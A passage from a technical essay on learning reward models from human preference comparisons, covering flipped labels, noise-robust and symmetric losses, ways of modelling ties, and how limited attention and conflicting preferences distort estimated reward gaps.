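| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

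If the model gives a recorded choice only a 5% chance, the record is quite likely to be a flip. The noisy-label likelihood then pushes the model only weakly toward the recorded choice, while the unbiased loss pushes it harder than the ordinary loss. The unbiased loss relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel this push, and if a pair has only one label, those correct labels must come from other pairs.

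Even when the model is nearly certain of the recorded choice, the unbiased loss also keeps widening the gap, with a gradient of magnitude at least 0.33 for each label. A network that memorises its labels can therefore lower this loss without limit. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* similarly warns that backward correction can be hard to train, and reports that forward correction often performs better.

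Forward correction does not prevent memorisation either. *Label Noise* (2023) notes that noisy labels set a minimum for the average loss a model can reach without memorising them, and proposes keeping the training loss from falling below it. If 20% of labels are flips and the judges' choices are otherwise deterministic, this minimum is 0.50 per label. A network that fits every flip can lower the forward-corrected loss to 0.22, so a training loss between 0.22 and 0.50 is a sign of memorised flips. Randomness in the judges' choices would raise the minimum further.

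Neither loss recovers the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of a policy trained with the unbiased loss. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so matching the bound for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data.

| Flip rate | Error limit, relative to clean data | Data needed for the same limit |
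|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times |

When the gap is large, flipped labels increase the number of votes needed by more than the table suggests. At a flip rate of 20%, estimating a gap close to zero takes 2.8 times as many votes as with clean labels, but estimating a gap of 3 equally well takes about 11 times as many. This is because the rare votes for the Zuma answer are very informative about the size of the gap when labels are clean, but with flips, most votes for that answer are errors, and the informative ones are hard to pick out.

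### The flip rate has to come from somewhere

Both corrections depend on ε, the flip rate the developer assumes. The table shows the estimated gap when the true gap is 3 and the true flip rate is 20%, but the developer assumes a different rate.

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 |
| 5% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.65 |
| 15% | 2.07 |
| 20% | 3.00 |
| 22% | 4.18 |
| 25% | infinite |

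If the assumed flip rate is too low, the loss corrects only part of the shrinkage. Setting it slightly too high is worse, because the best fit can become an infinite gap. Only 22.8% of the records favour the Zuma answer, but a flip rate of 25% would make 25% of them favour it even if every judge chose Ramaphosa.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the unbiased loss as a standard technique and says that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. That range is too wide to help much in estimating the size of a gap. If the true gap is 3 and the true noise rate is 20%, assumed rates within the range give estimates from 1.40 to 3. If the true rate is instead 5%, any assumed rate above about 9% makes the estimate infinite.

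Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate ε as known in their theory and tune it in practice. For HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. But accuracy depends on which of the two responses gets the higher reward, and with enough data that is the same for every assumed rate below one half. The value with the best accuracy may therefore be useful for training without being an estimate of the actual flip rate.

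Asking people to confirm their choices may miss many errors. Wu's participants sometimes had to justify a choice on a page that displayed the response they had selected, but in four of each person's 20 trials, the page secretly displayed the other response. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one person chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

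This doesn't measure how often people click on the wrong response or mean they had no preference. Some of their justifications described the response they had originally chosen. The page showed only one response, without its original label, so a confirmation screen with both responses might catch more errors. But a sensible-sounding justification is poor evidence that the label is right.

In principle, a developer can estimate a constant flip rate from the comparisons alone. In the example with true gaps of 1, 3 and 4, the two smaller corrected gaps sum to the largest only if the developer assumes the correct rate of 20%. This method needs many votes on each pair, and the judges' own choices must follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If they don't, flips and unusual preferences can be indistinguishable. For example, the three 80% preferences that no set of rewards can fit are also exactly what judges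 would produce if they always ranked A above B above C and 20% of the labels were flipped.

### Symmetric losses keep the order and give up the size

Some losses tolerate flipped labels even when the flip rate is unknown. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies losses whose penalties for a gap of z and a gap of −z add up to the same constant K for every z. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), for which K is 1. This loss equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice.

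If the loss on a correct label is ℓ(z), the loss on the flipped label is K − ℓ(z). With a flip rate of ε, the average is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Flips therefore multiply the loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so the same rewards still minimise it as long as ε is below one half. The ordinary loss lacks this property because the sum of its two penalties grows with the size of the gap.

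The drawback of symmetric losses is that the best-fitting gap no longer depends on how strong the preference is. Under the sigmoid loss, widening the gap in favour of the majority's choice always lowers the average penalty, so the best-fitting gap is infinite whether people make that choice 51% or 99% of the time. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, stops falling once the gap reaches 1, so every gap of 1 or more fits equally well. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that no symmetric loss recovers the exact size of the rewards.

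In practice, training stops before the estimated gaps become infinite, and they grow faster for stronger preferences. At the start of training with the sigmoid loss, the estimated gap grows about six times as fast for a pair with a true gap of 3 as for one with a true gap of 0.3, with or without flipped labels. The final gaps may therefore contain some information about preference strength, but their size depends on how long the developer trains.

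Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward puts responses in the right order, the best policy under that reward improves on the starting model. This is a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy for a given β, which requires the right gaps between rewards.

One experiment tested how well learned rewards preserve the correct order when data is limited, using 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits. Each image's reward was the digit it showed. Simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model had to learn to rank the larger digit higher.

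| Flip rate | Ordinary loss | Sigmoid loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

With unlimited data, the ordinary loss would also have kept the right order at every flip rate in the table. But these models trained on the same labels a hundred times, so with the ordinary loss they could fit individual flipped labels. The sigmoid loss gives little weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts. When the model assigns a label a probability of 5%, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of about 0.05 under the sigmoid loss, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss.

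Liang and colleagues combine the two kinds of loss. The gradient of their loss with respect to the gap is proportional in size to (1 − p)(1 + αp), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice and α sets how much of the sigmoid loss to mix in. The estimated gaps are finite, but their size depends on α. For a true gap of 3 with 20% of labels flipped, an α of 1 gives an estimate of 1.68 and an α of 6 gives 2.82. With clean labels, the same settings give 3.66 and 4.90, so the loss widens gaps whether or not flips have shrunk them.

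Nishimori and colleagues also consider judges who err more often in one direction. If people tend to click on the left-hand response, their error rate is higher when the better response is on the right. Randomly swapping the positions makes the errors behave like flips at a single average rate.

But Nishimori and colleagues also give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. Swapping positions does not correct this bias, because the annotator is wrong exactly when the older model's response is better, so the flip rate depends on which responses are in the pair.

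### Flip rates that depend on the pair

People are more likely to mislabel a pair of long or technical responses than a pair in which one answer is plainly absurd. Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair its own flip rate. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, combines the noisy-label likelihood with a small additional model that predicts the flip rate from the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is under the language model, and their estimated rewards. Training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

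In their main experiments, they flipped labels according to such features and measured how often the trained model ranked clean held-out pairs correctly. The table shows the results for a one-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Smoothing | Unbiased loss | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
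| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The unbiased loss did worse than chance at 40%, because it relies on correct labels outnumbering flips among similar pairs, and here the flips were concentrated on particular kinds of pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure with HH-RLHF when the flips favoured shorter responses. Once the researchers had flipped at least 20% of the labels, a method designed for noisy labels ranked responses less accurately than ordinary DPO.

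The conditions in Xu and colleagues' experiment suited their method. The researchers scored every pair with a simulated flip model and reversed the label whenever the score exceeded 0.8, so similar pairs either all had their labels reversed or all kept them. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they let the flip model in their method use only the length features, but length helped determine the flips. Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to follow a few measurable features so closely.

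The features also miss errors caused by a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Their values stay the same if the two responses trade places, so the predicted flip rate can depend on how much the lengths differ but not on which response is longer. A judge who always favours the longer response mislabels only the pairs in which the shorter one is better, and a flip rate based only on the size of the difference cannot describe this pattern.

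The more basic problem is that each pair provides one observable number, the share of records that favour the first response, while the model has two unknowns, the gap and the flip rate. If 70% of the records favour the first response, the cause could be a 70% preference recorded without errors or a stronger preference with some labels flipped.

| Flip rate for this pair | Gap that fits the records |
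|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 1.61 |
| 30% | infinite |
| 90% | −1.10 |

All four rows fit the records perfectly, and more votes on the pair would not help choose between them. If flip rates above one half are possible, even the order of the two responses is uncertain.

One of Xu and colleagues' two main theorems shows that training recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are known, and the other shows that it recovers the flip rates if the true preference probabilities are known. Neither shows that both can be recovered from the labels alone. When the method does separate them, it relies on additional assumptions, such as a flip rate that depends on only a few features, or on an early stage of training in which the network learns the general pattern before it fits the errors.

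Those assumptions are hardest to check when a pair's labels are split evenly. An even split fits a gap of zero with any flip rate, but it also fits a gap of any size if the flip rate for that pair is 50%. With the flip rate set to 50%, the noisy-label likelihood gives the labels no weight. Under the ordinary loss, each label still pushes the gap towards its recorded winner, so an even split pulls the estimated gap to zero.

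## Ties and forced choices

In one comparison from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the person, and the other asks what kind of program the person wants. The first response is labelled the winner, though most people would probably call this a tie. Across ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the data, the average difference between the two responses' scores was only 0.0027. Liu, Ge and Zhu use the example to argue that labelling interfaces should let people declare a tie.

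Judges who can't declare a tie have to make a forced choice between the two responses. Some developers let judges declare ties but then discard the tied pairs. Either practice can distort reward gaps, because people also declare ties between responses that differ slightly in quality.

### A threshold for noticing a difference

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge cannot detect very small differences and so declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. The perceived difference is the true gap Δ plus a random disturbance. If the threshold is ln θ, then

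P(first chosen) = σ(Δ − ln θ)

P(second chosen) = σ(−Δ − ln θ)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. A larger θ means more ties. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is two thirds when θ is 5, the value that Liu, Ge and Zhu use most.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers that both name Ramaphosa, but only one also advises checking a recent source. If θ is 5 and the true gap is 1, on average 35 people choose the answer with the advice, 7 choose the other, and 58 declare a tie.

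### When tied judges toss a coin

Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that judges who see a tie pick at random when forced to choose. The 58 tied judges then split evenly, and the records favour the answer with the advice by 64 to 36. The log-odds are 0.58, so a reward model that fits the records perfectly estimates a gap of 0.58 instead of 1.

To get the general formula, add half the probability of a tie to each response's probability of being chosen. Over a common denominator, the first response's share of the records is proportional to e^Δ(2θe^Δ + 1 + θ²) and the second's to (1 + θ²)e^Δ + 2θ. The estimated gap is the logarithm of their ratio:

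estimated gap = Δ + ln[(2θe^Δ + 1 + θ²) / ((1 + θ²)e^Δ + 2θ)]

When Δ is positive, the fraction is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the gap shrinks. As Δ grows, the fraction approaches 2θ/(1 + θ²), so the gap never shrinks by more than ln((1 + θ²)/2θ). When θ is 5, this limit is 0.96, a true gap of 3 becomes 2.15, and one of 5 becomes 4.06.

Flipped labels, by contrast, put a ceiling on the estimated gap. A flip rate of 20% shrinks a gap of 1 about as much as deciding ties by coin toss does, but it shrinks a gap of 5 to 1.36, because flips are equally common at every gap, while only 3% of judges declare a tie at a gap of 5. For true gaps of 3 and 1, coin-tossed ties raise the ratio between the estimates from 3 to 3.7, while flips lower it below 3.

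Counting a tie as half a choice for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives the same estimate as deciding it by coin toss, with enough data. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Chatbot Arena also counted ties this way when it ranked language models. *EditReward* (2025), which covers edited images, turns some tied pairs into two training examples with opposite labels, because each image is better in some respect. For a single overall reward, this is equivalent to counting half a choice for each image, but with twice the weight.

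### Discarding ties

Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before training with DPO. Discarding the 58 ties in the example leaves 35 votes to 7 and an estimated gap of about 1.64. Without a threshold, 73 people would have chosen the better answer and 27 the other. The threshold removes about half of the first group but three quarters of the second, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. Under the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties adds up to ln θ to the gap, which is 1.61 when θ is 5.

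Roger Davidson proposed a different model of ties in 1970. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two responses' probabilities of being chosen. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the proportions

first chosen : second chosen : tie = e^Δ : 1 : 2ν × e^(Δ/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. The odds of the first response over the second are e^Δ for every value of ν, so discarding ties leaves the gap unchanged. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that Davidson's model thereby respects Luce's choice axiom, which implies that adding a further option does not change the relative odds of the others. In the Rao–Kupper model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, the threshold affects both whether a judge declares a tie and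 which response wins otherwise, so the choices that remain after discarding ties do not follow a logistic curve.

The table compares the estimated gaps when both models are set so that two equally good responses tie two thirds of the time (θ = 5 and ν = 2).

| True gap | Rao–Kupper, coin toss | Rao–Kupper, ties discarded | Davidson, coin toss | Davidson, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.64 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
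| 2 | 1.30 | 3.12 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 4.40 | 1.07 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 6.58 | 1.92 | 5.00 |

Ties can therefore shrink the gap, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the developer handles them and which model is true. The limit that Liu, Ge and Zhu derive also depends on the Rao–Kupper model. Under Davidson's model, deciding ties by coin toss removes more than half of every gap in the table, and the loss keeps growing as the gap widens, because ties stay common even when one response is much better. At a gap of 5, a quarter of judges would still declare a tie.

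A developer cannot tell from votes on a single pair which model is right. The split of 35, 7 and 58 fits the Rao–Kupper model with a gap of 1 and Davidson's equally well with a gap of 1.64 and a ν of about 1.9. The developer would need many votes on several pairs, including some with a clear favourite, where the predicted tie rates differ most.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted the paper's data worse than splitting or dropping ties did. But the data were the results of machine-learning algorithms, not people's judgements, and predicting three outcomes, as Davidson's model does, is harder than predicting two.

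Whether ties are dropped or split matters less if judges declare them only between responses of exactly equal quality. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict the results of actions in simple games, used a simulated judge of this kind. Dropping and splitting ties gave similar results, and neither was consistently better. This is what one would expect under the Rao–Kupper model, since a judge who notices every difference has a threshold of zero.

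### What a network learns without ties

The formulas assume a perfect fit, but in practice discarding ties also removes training examples in which the reward gap should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues tested the effect on machine translation. A language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers then trained the model with ordinary DPO or with versions based on the two tie models. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the implied reward gap on new pairs when β was 0.1.

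| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version on both | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version on both | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the average gap on tied pairs was near zero, but individual tied pairs often had very large gaps in one direction or the other. Leaving out ties probably explains only part of these large gaps. The translation with the higher metric score always won, so there were no opposite choices to limit the gaps.

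Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, which may be why developers discard such pairs. The tie models produced translations about as good as those from DPO on clear pairs, and kept the policy closer to the starting model.

### Whether tied judges really choose at random

In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge who declares a tie still perceives a difference, but one too small to report. If the judge has to choose and follows that slight impression, the first response wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero. This happens with probability σ(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model, so forcing the choice causes no bias. The shrinkage that Liu, Ge and Zhu derive comes entirely from the assumption that judges who would have declared a tie ignore their impressions.

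With θ at 5, 65% of the judges who declare a tie lean towards the better response when the true gap is 1, and 80% do when it is 3. If half of the tied judges followed their leaning and half tossed a coin, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.78, rather than to 0.58 as it would if they all tossed a coin.

A researcher could test whether declared ties hide weak preferences by asking people who declare a tie to choose anyway, and counting how often they pick the response that other judges prefer. Research on perception suggests they would do better than chance. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves on tiny differences in pressure on a finger, and their guesses were right more than half the time even when they felt no preference for either answer.

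In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators could still distinguish the quality of two videos to which they had given the same score out of five. This is only a hint about ties, because equal scores are not the same as a declared tie, and comparing long texts is quite different from sensing pressure. Judges who see no difference might also pick whichever response is longer or on the left. Randomizing positions would make the left-hand picks random, but a habit of picking the longer response would teach the reward model a preference that nobody holds.

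The threshold may not be the same for every prompt either. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of public votes comparing language models, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. The models' overall ratings hardly mattered, since even the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps had only 4–11% fewer draws.

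This could mean that easy questions produce answers of more equal quality, since even a weak model can answer them well. It could also mean that people need a bigger difference between answers before they choose one. In that case, breaking ties by coin toss would shrink the same true gap by different amounts on different prompts. A gap of 1 would become 0.90 where θ is 2 and 0.36 where θ is 10, and no single β could correct both.

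### What Liu, Ge and Zhu's experiments show

Liu, Ge and Zhu first simulated judges who followed the Rao–Kupper model and tossed a coin when tied. They trained one reward model on the forced choices and another on the same data with the ties marked. Marking the ties reduced the average error in the gap by 0.021 when θ was 2, 0.024 when it was 5 and 0.035 when it was 10. The benefit rose with θ, as the formula predicts, but by less than it implies. For small gaps, the share lost to coin tosses should rise from 11% to 67% over this range, so the benefit should have grown about sixfold. Other errors in training probably had a larger effect.

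They also propose a correction for existing data without ties. At each training step, it assumes that coin tosses have already shrunk the model's current gap, calculates the larger gap before shrinking, and uses that in the ordinary loss. As written, this shrinks the gap a second time. If the true gap is 1, the log-odds of the forced choices are 0.58, so training settles when the enlarged gap is 0.58 and the model's own gap is only 0.33. To recover the true gap, the loss would have to shrink the model's gap before comparing it with the recorded choices, much as the noisy-label likelihood does for flips.

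The correction nevertheless improved accuracy on HH-RLHF. A model with 160 million parameters ranked 53.3% of test pairs correctly with ordinary DPO, 55.8% with θ at 2, 60.4% at 5 and 59.6% at 10. But the formula never changes which response has the higher reward, so removing its bias should not affect accuracy given enough data. All four figures are multiples of 1/240, which would fit a test of 240 pairs. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about six percentage points.

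Liu, Ge and Zhu compared responses from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the corrected version of DPO against responses from one trained with ordinary DPO. The corrected version won 55.8% of the comparisons when the language model Llama3-70b was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2-72b was. These figures exclude ties.

The last experiment included ties, but the same two language models marked them. Llama marked 847 (about 0.5%) of HH-RLHF's more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%). People declare ties far more often in public voting, though they are judging different responses. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found a similar problem with GPT-4.1, which declared ties in only 4.25% of the comparisons it judged and often missed the ties that people had declared.

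Liu, Ge and Zhu trained models on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. DPO with a tie model beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties grew, and most often when every pair was a tie. DPO training begins with the policy identical to the starting model, so all its implied gaps are zero. That is already the best fit for a tie, so training on ties alone changes nothing. In the all-ties case, the starting model therefore beat a model that DPO had trained to prefer one of two equally good responses. This is a reason not to force choices on such pairs, but it is little evidence about the size of other gaps.

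### Later work with ties

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, used the Rao–Kupper model for DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. A common version of the dataset uses these scores to mark one response in each pair as preferred, even when the scores are equal. For example, two responses that correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet both score 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred.

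Guo and colleagues treated equal scores as ties and report better results than ordinary DPO, even on data without ties. On such data, their loss is −log σ(Δ − ln θ), which is the margin loss for graded labels with the same grade for every pair. The improvement on those data must therefore come from the margin.

The video study by Liu, Liu and colleagues is more informative because people declared the ties. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt, and could declare a tie on any of the three. The team trained some reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and others with the Rao–Kupper loss, with θ set to 5. To measure accuracy on all pairs, including ties, they counted a pair as a predicted tie if the gap between the two videos' estimated rewards was below a cutoff, which they chose to maximize each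 model's accuracy.

| Quality judged | All pairs: random scores | All pairs: Bradley–Terry | All pairs: Rao–Kupper | Without ties: Bradley–Terry | Without ties: Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.4% | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with prompt | 37.3% | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |

Random scores did surprisingly well on motion, presumably because a high cutoff counts nearly every pair as a tie. The Bradley–Terry model did barely better, so the size of its gaps was almost no help in identifying the pairs people had found equal. The Rao–Kupper model's gaps identified ties better for visual and motion quality, while the two models ranked the untied pairs about equally well. This is good evidence that a reward model learns from declared ties where gaps should be small, but it does not show whether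 the larger gaps became more accurate. Developers of video models still use this loss, including in *Reward Lightning* (2026), again with a value of 5.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests language reward models on 102 questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To score well, a model must give every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be wider than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers, so that training does not favour "red" over "green" more strongly than it favours a right answer over a wrong one.

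Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Even the best versions for each combination of base model and training data scored anywhere from 49.1 to 88.3 on these questions. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 and 56.0 when trained on each of two datasets alone, but 87.6 when trained on both. A reward model can therefore learn to treat equally good answers alike without tie labels, at least when the answers are short and the wrong ones are plainly wrong.

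## Why a near-even vote does not always mean a small difference

People can split almost evenly over two responses when the responses are about equally good, when one is much better, or when people care a great deal about which one they get. Bradley–Terry turns a vote of 52% to 48% into a reward gap of 0.08 in all three cases.

- In a close pair, the two responses are about equally good, like two accurate summaries of the same article.
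- In a hidden pair, one response is much better but few judges notice why. Two programs might look equally tidy although one of them occasionally deletes the wrong file.
- In a disputed pair, people have strong preferences that conflict. In one pair from MultiPref, the responses discuss whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53, and annotators disagreed about which length was right.

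A gap near zero is correct only for the close pair.

### How attention changes the vote

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, offers a model of hidden pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a choice equal the true gap Δ. Xing instead assumes that

log-odds = d + a × Δ

Here Δ is the gap a judge would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier a, which is never negative, sets how strongly that gap affects the choice. The default tendency d covers everything that sways the judge regardless of quality, such as a habit of picking the response on the left.

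The formula comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In the theory's standard version, a equals 1 divided by the effort of getting information, so a is low when checking the responses is laborious. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but treats the formula as an assumption.

Suppose one program is better than another by a gap of 3. If judges pay full attention, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1, 95% of them choose the better program. With a multiplier of 0.1, only 57% do, the same share as if the gap were 0.3 and judges paid full attention.

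If the multiplier is 0.1 for every pair, it does little harm, because a smaller β compensates. Some default tendencies also fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. If people favour bullet points to the same degree wherever they appear, the reward model can add a bonus to every response that has them. The rewards then predict the votes exactly, but they reflect format as well as quality.

Uneven attention is worse, because the log-odds no longer add up across pairs as Bradley–Terry requires. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The table uses a version in which people compare each pair equally often.

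| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Choose the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.11 |

The fitted reward ranks B above A, even though the majority is right for every pair. B beats C by a wide margin in the votes and A beats C by only a narrow one, which together imply that B is much better than A. The majority for A over B is too small to outweigh this. Something similar could happen if B and C were two versions of a program that differed in one line, while A solved the problem in a completely different way. The difference between B and C would be easy to spot, but comparing A with either would take effort.

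### Why more labels do not separate the explanations

The votes on a pair provide one number, the log-odds, while Xing's formula has three unknowns. A 60% vote for A over B fits all of these explanations:

| True gap | Attention multiplier | Default tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.4 |

Xing proves that, for a whole dataset, any rewards and attention multipliers can fit the choice probabilities exactly, given some set of default tendencies. If we rule out default tendencies, the rewards must rank each pair as the majority does, but the gaps between them can still be any size. A bigger reward model can't resolve this ambiguity, because the competing explanations predict the same labels.

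Even finding out which response is better can take a very large number of votes. Suppose the attention multiplier is known, there is no default tendency, and the question is whether the true gap is +Δ or −Δ. To keep the chance of a wrong answer below e, any method needs at least

4(1 − 2e)² / (aΔ)²

votes, so halving the attention multiplies this minimum by four. The next table applies the formula to a gap of 3 and a 5% chance of error. It also gives the number of votes at which a simple majority would be right 95% of the time.

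| Attention multiplier | Choose the better response | Minimum votes | Votes for a reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36 | about 120 |
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 3,600 | about 12,000 |

This affects which pairs a developer should send out for labelling. Under Bradley–Terry, a label gives the most information about the gap when the vote is nearly even, which favours spending the labelling budget on near-even pairs. In Xing's model, the information in each label is also proportional to a², where a is the multiplier. When a is 0.1, a label on a hidden pair gives 1% as much information about the gap as it would under Bradley–Terry.

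### The evidence from Chatbot Arena

If uneven attention matters in practice, the log-odds from real votes should not add up across pairs of models. Xing looked for this in 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing gave each model the single score that best fitted the votes, then measured what share of the squared log-odds the scores left unexplained.

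The unexplained share was 4.2%. In simulated votes where every model had a single score, sampling noise alone left 2.5% unexplained on average, and the share reached 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100.

This is fairly good evidence that single scores do not fit the votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny. After correcting for sampling noise, Xing estimates it at about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Counting ties as half a vote for each model also weakened the result (p = 0.06).

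The evidence that attention is the cause is much weaker. Xing points out that pooling different people and prompts can produce the same pattern, for example if one model is better at code and another at poetry. The estimated excess was largest for coding, where answers are hard to check, but the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, which fits poorly with the attention explanation because mathematical answers can be just as hard to check.

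Xing also reanalysed a perception experiment that shows more directly how much the multiplier can vary. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The multiplier ranged from 0.45 for one person to 2.70 for another, so the first would get the smallest difference right 61% of the time and the second 94%. Eyesight and effort probably explain part of that range. If people who differ this much judge different pairs in a preference dataset, attention will also vary across the pairs.

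### When people want different things

Judges can pay close attention and still disagree about a pair. Suppose 70% of judges have a gap of +4 in favour of the first response and 30% have a gap of −4. Each group chooses its favourite 98% of the time, so the first response gets 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 69.3% of the votes. The pooled log-odds are 0.81, about half the average gap of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6.

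| Strength of each side's preference | Vote for the first response | Pooled estimate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 53.9% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 69.3% | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 70.0% | 0.85 | 16 |

The preference strength estimated from pooled votes is about right when people's preferences are mild. But when preferences are strong, each person already makes nearly the same choice every time, so caring ten times as much hardly changes the vote. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how many people favor each option.

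Pooling votes from different users can also rank two answers in the wrong order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The poorer users depend on that information. Suppose 80% of users prefer an answer without it by 0.6, and 20% prefer an answer with it by 5. The answer with the grant information gets 48% of the votes and an estimated gap of −0.07, although its average gap is +0.52.

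A developer might reasonably prefer to follow the majority rather than the average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend the average on technical grounds. Each person's rewards contain an unknown constant, and under mild assumptions only a weighted average, possibly with an added constant, ranks responses the same way whatever those constants are. If responses were scored by the reward of the worst-off person, their ranking could change with the constants. But averaging also assumes that a reward gap of 1 means the same for everyone, although a careful judge with a mild preference can have a larger gap than a hasty judge with a strong one.

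### Hidden context

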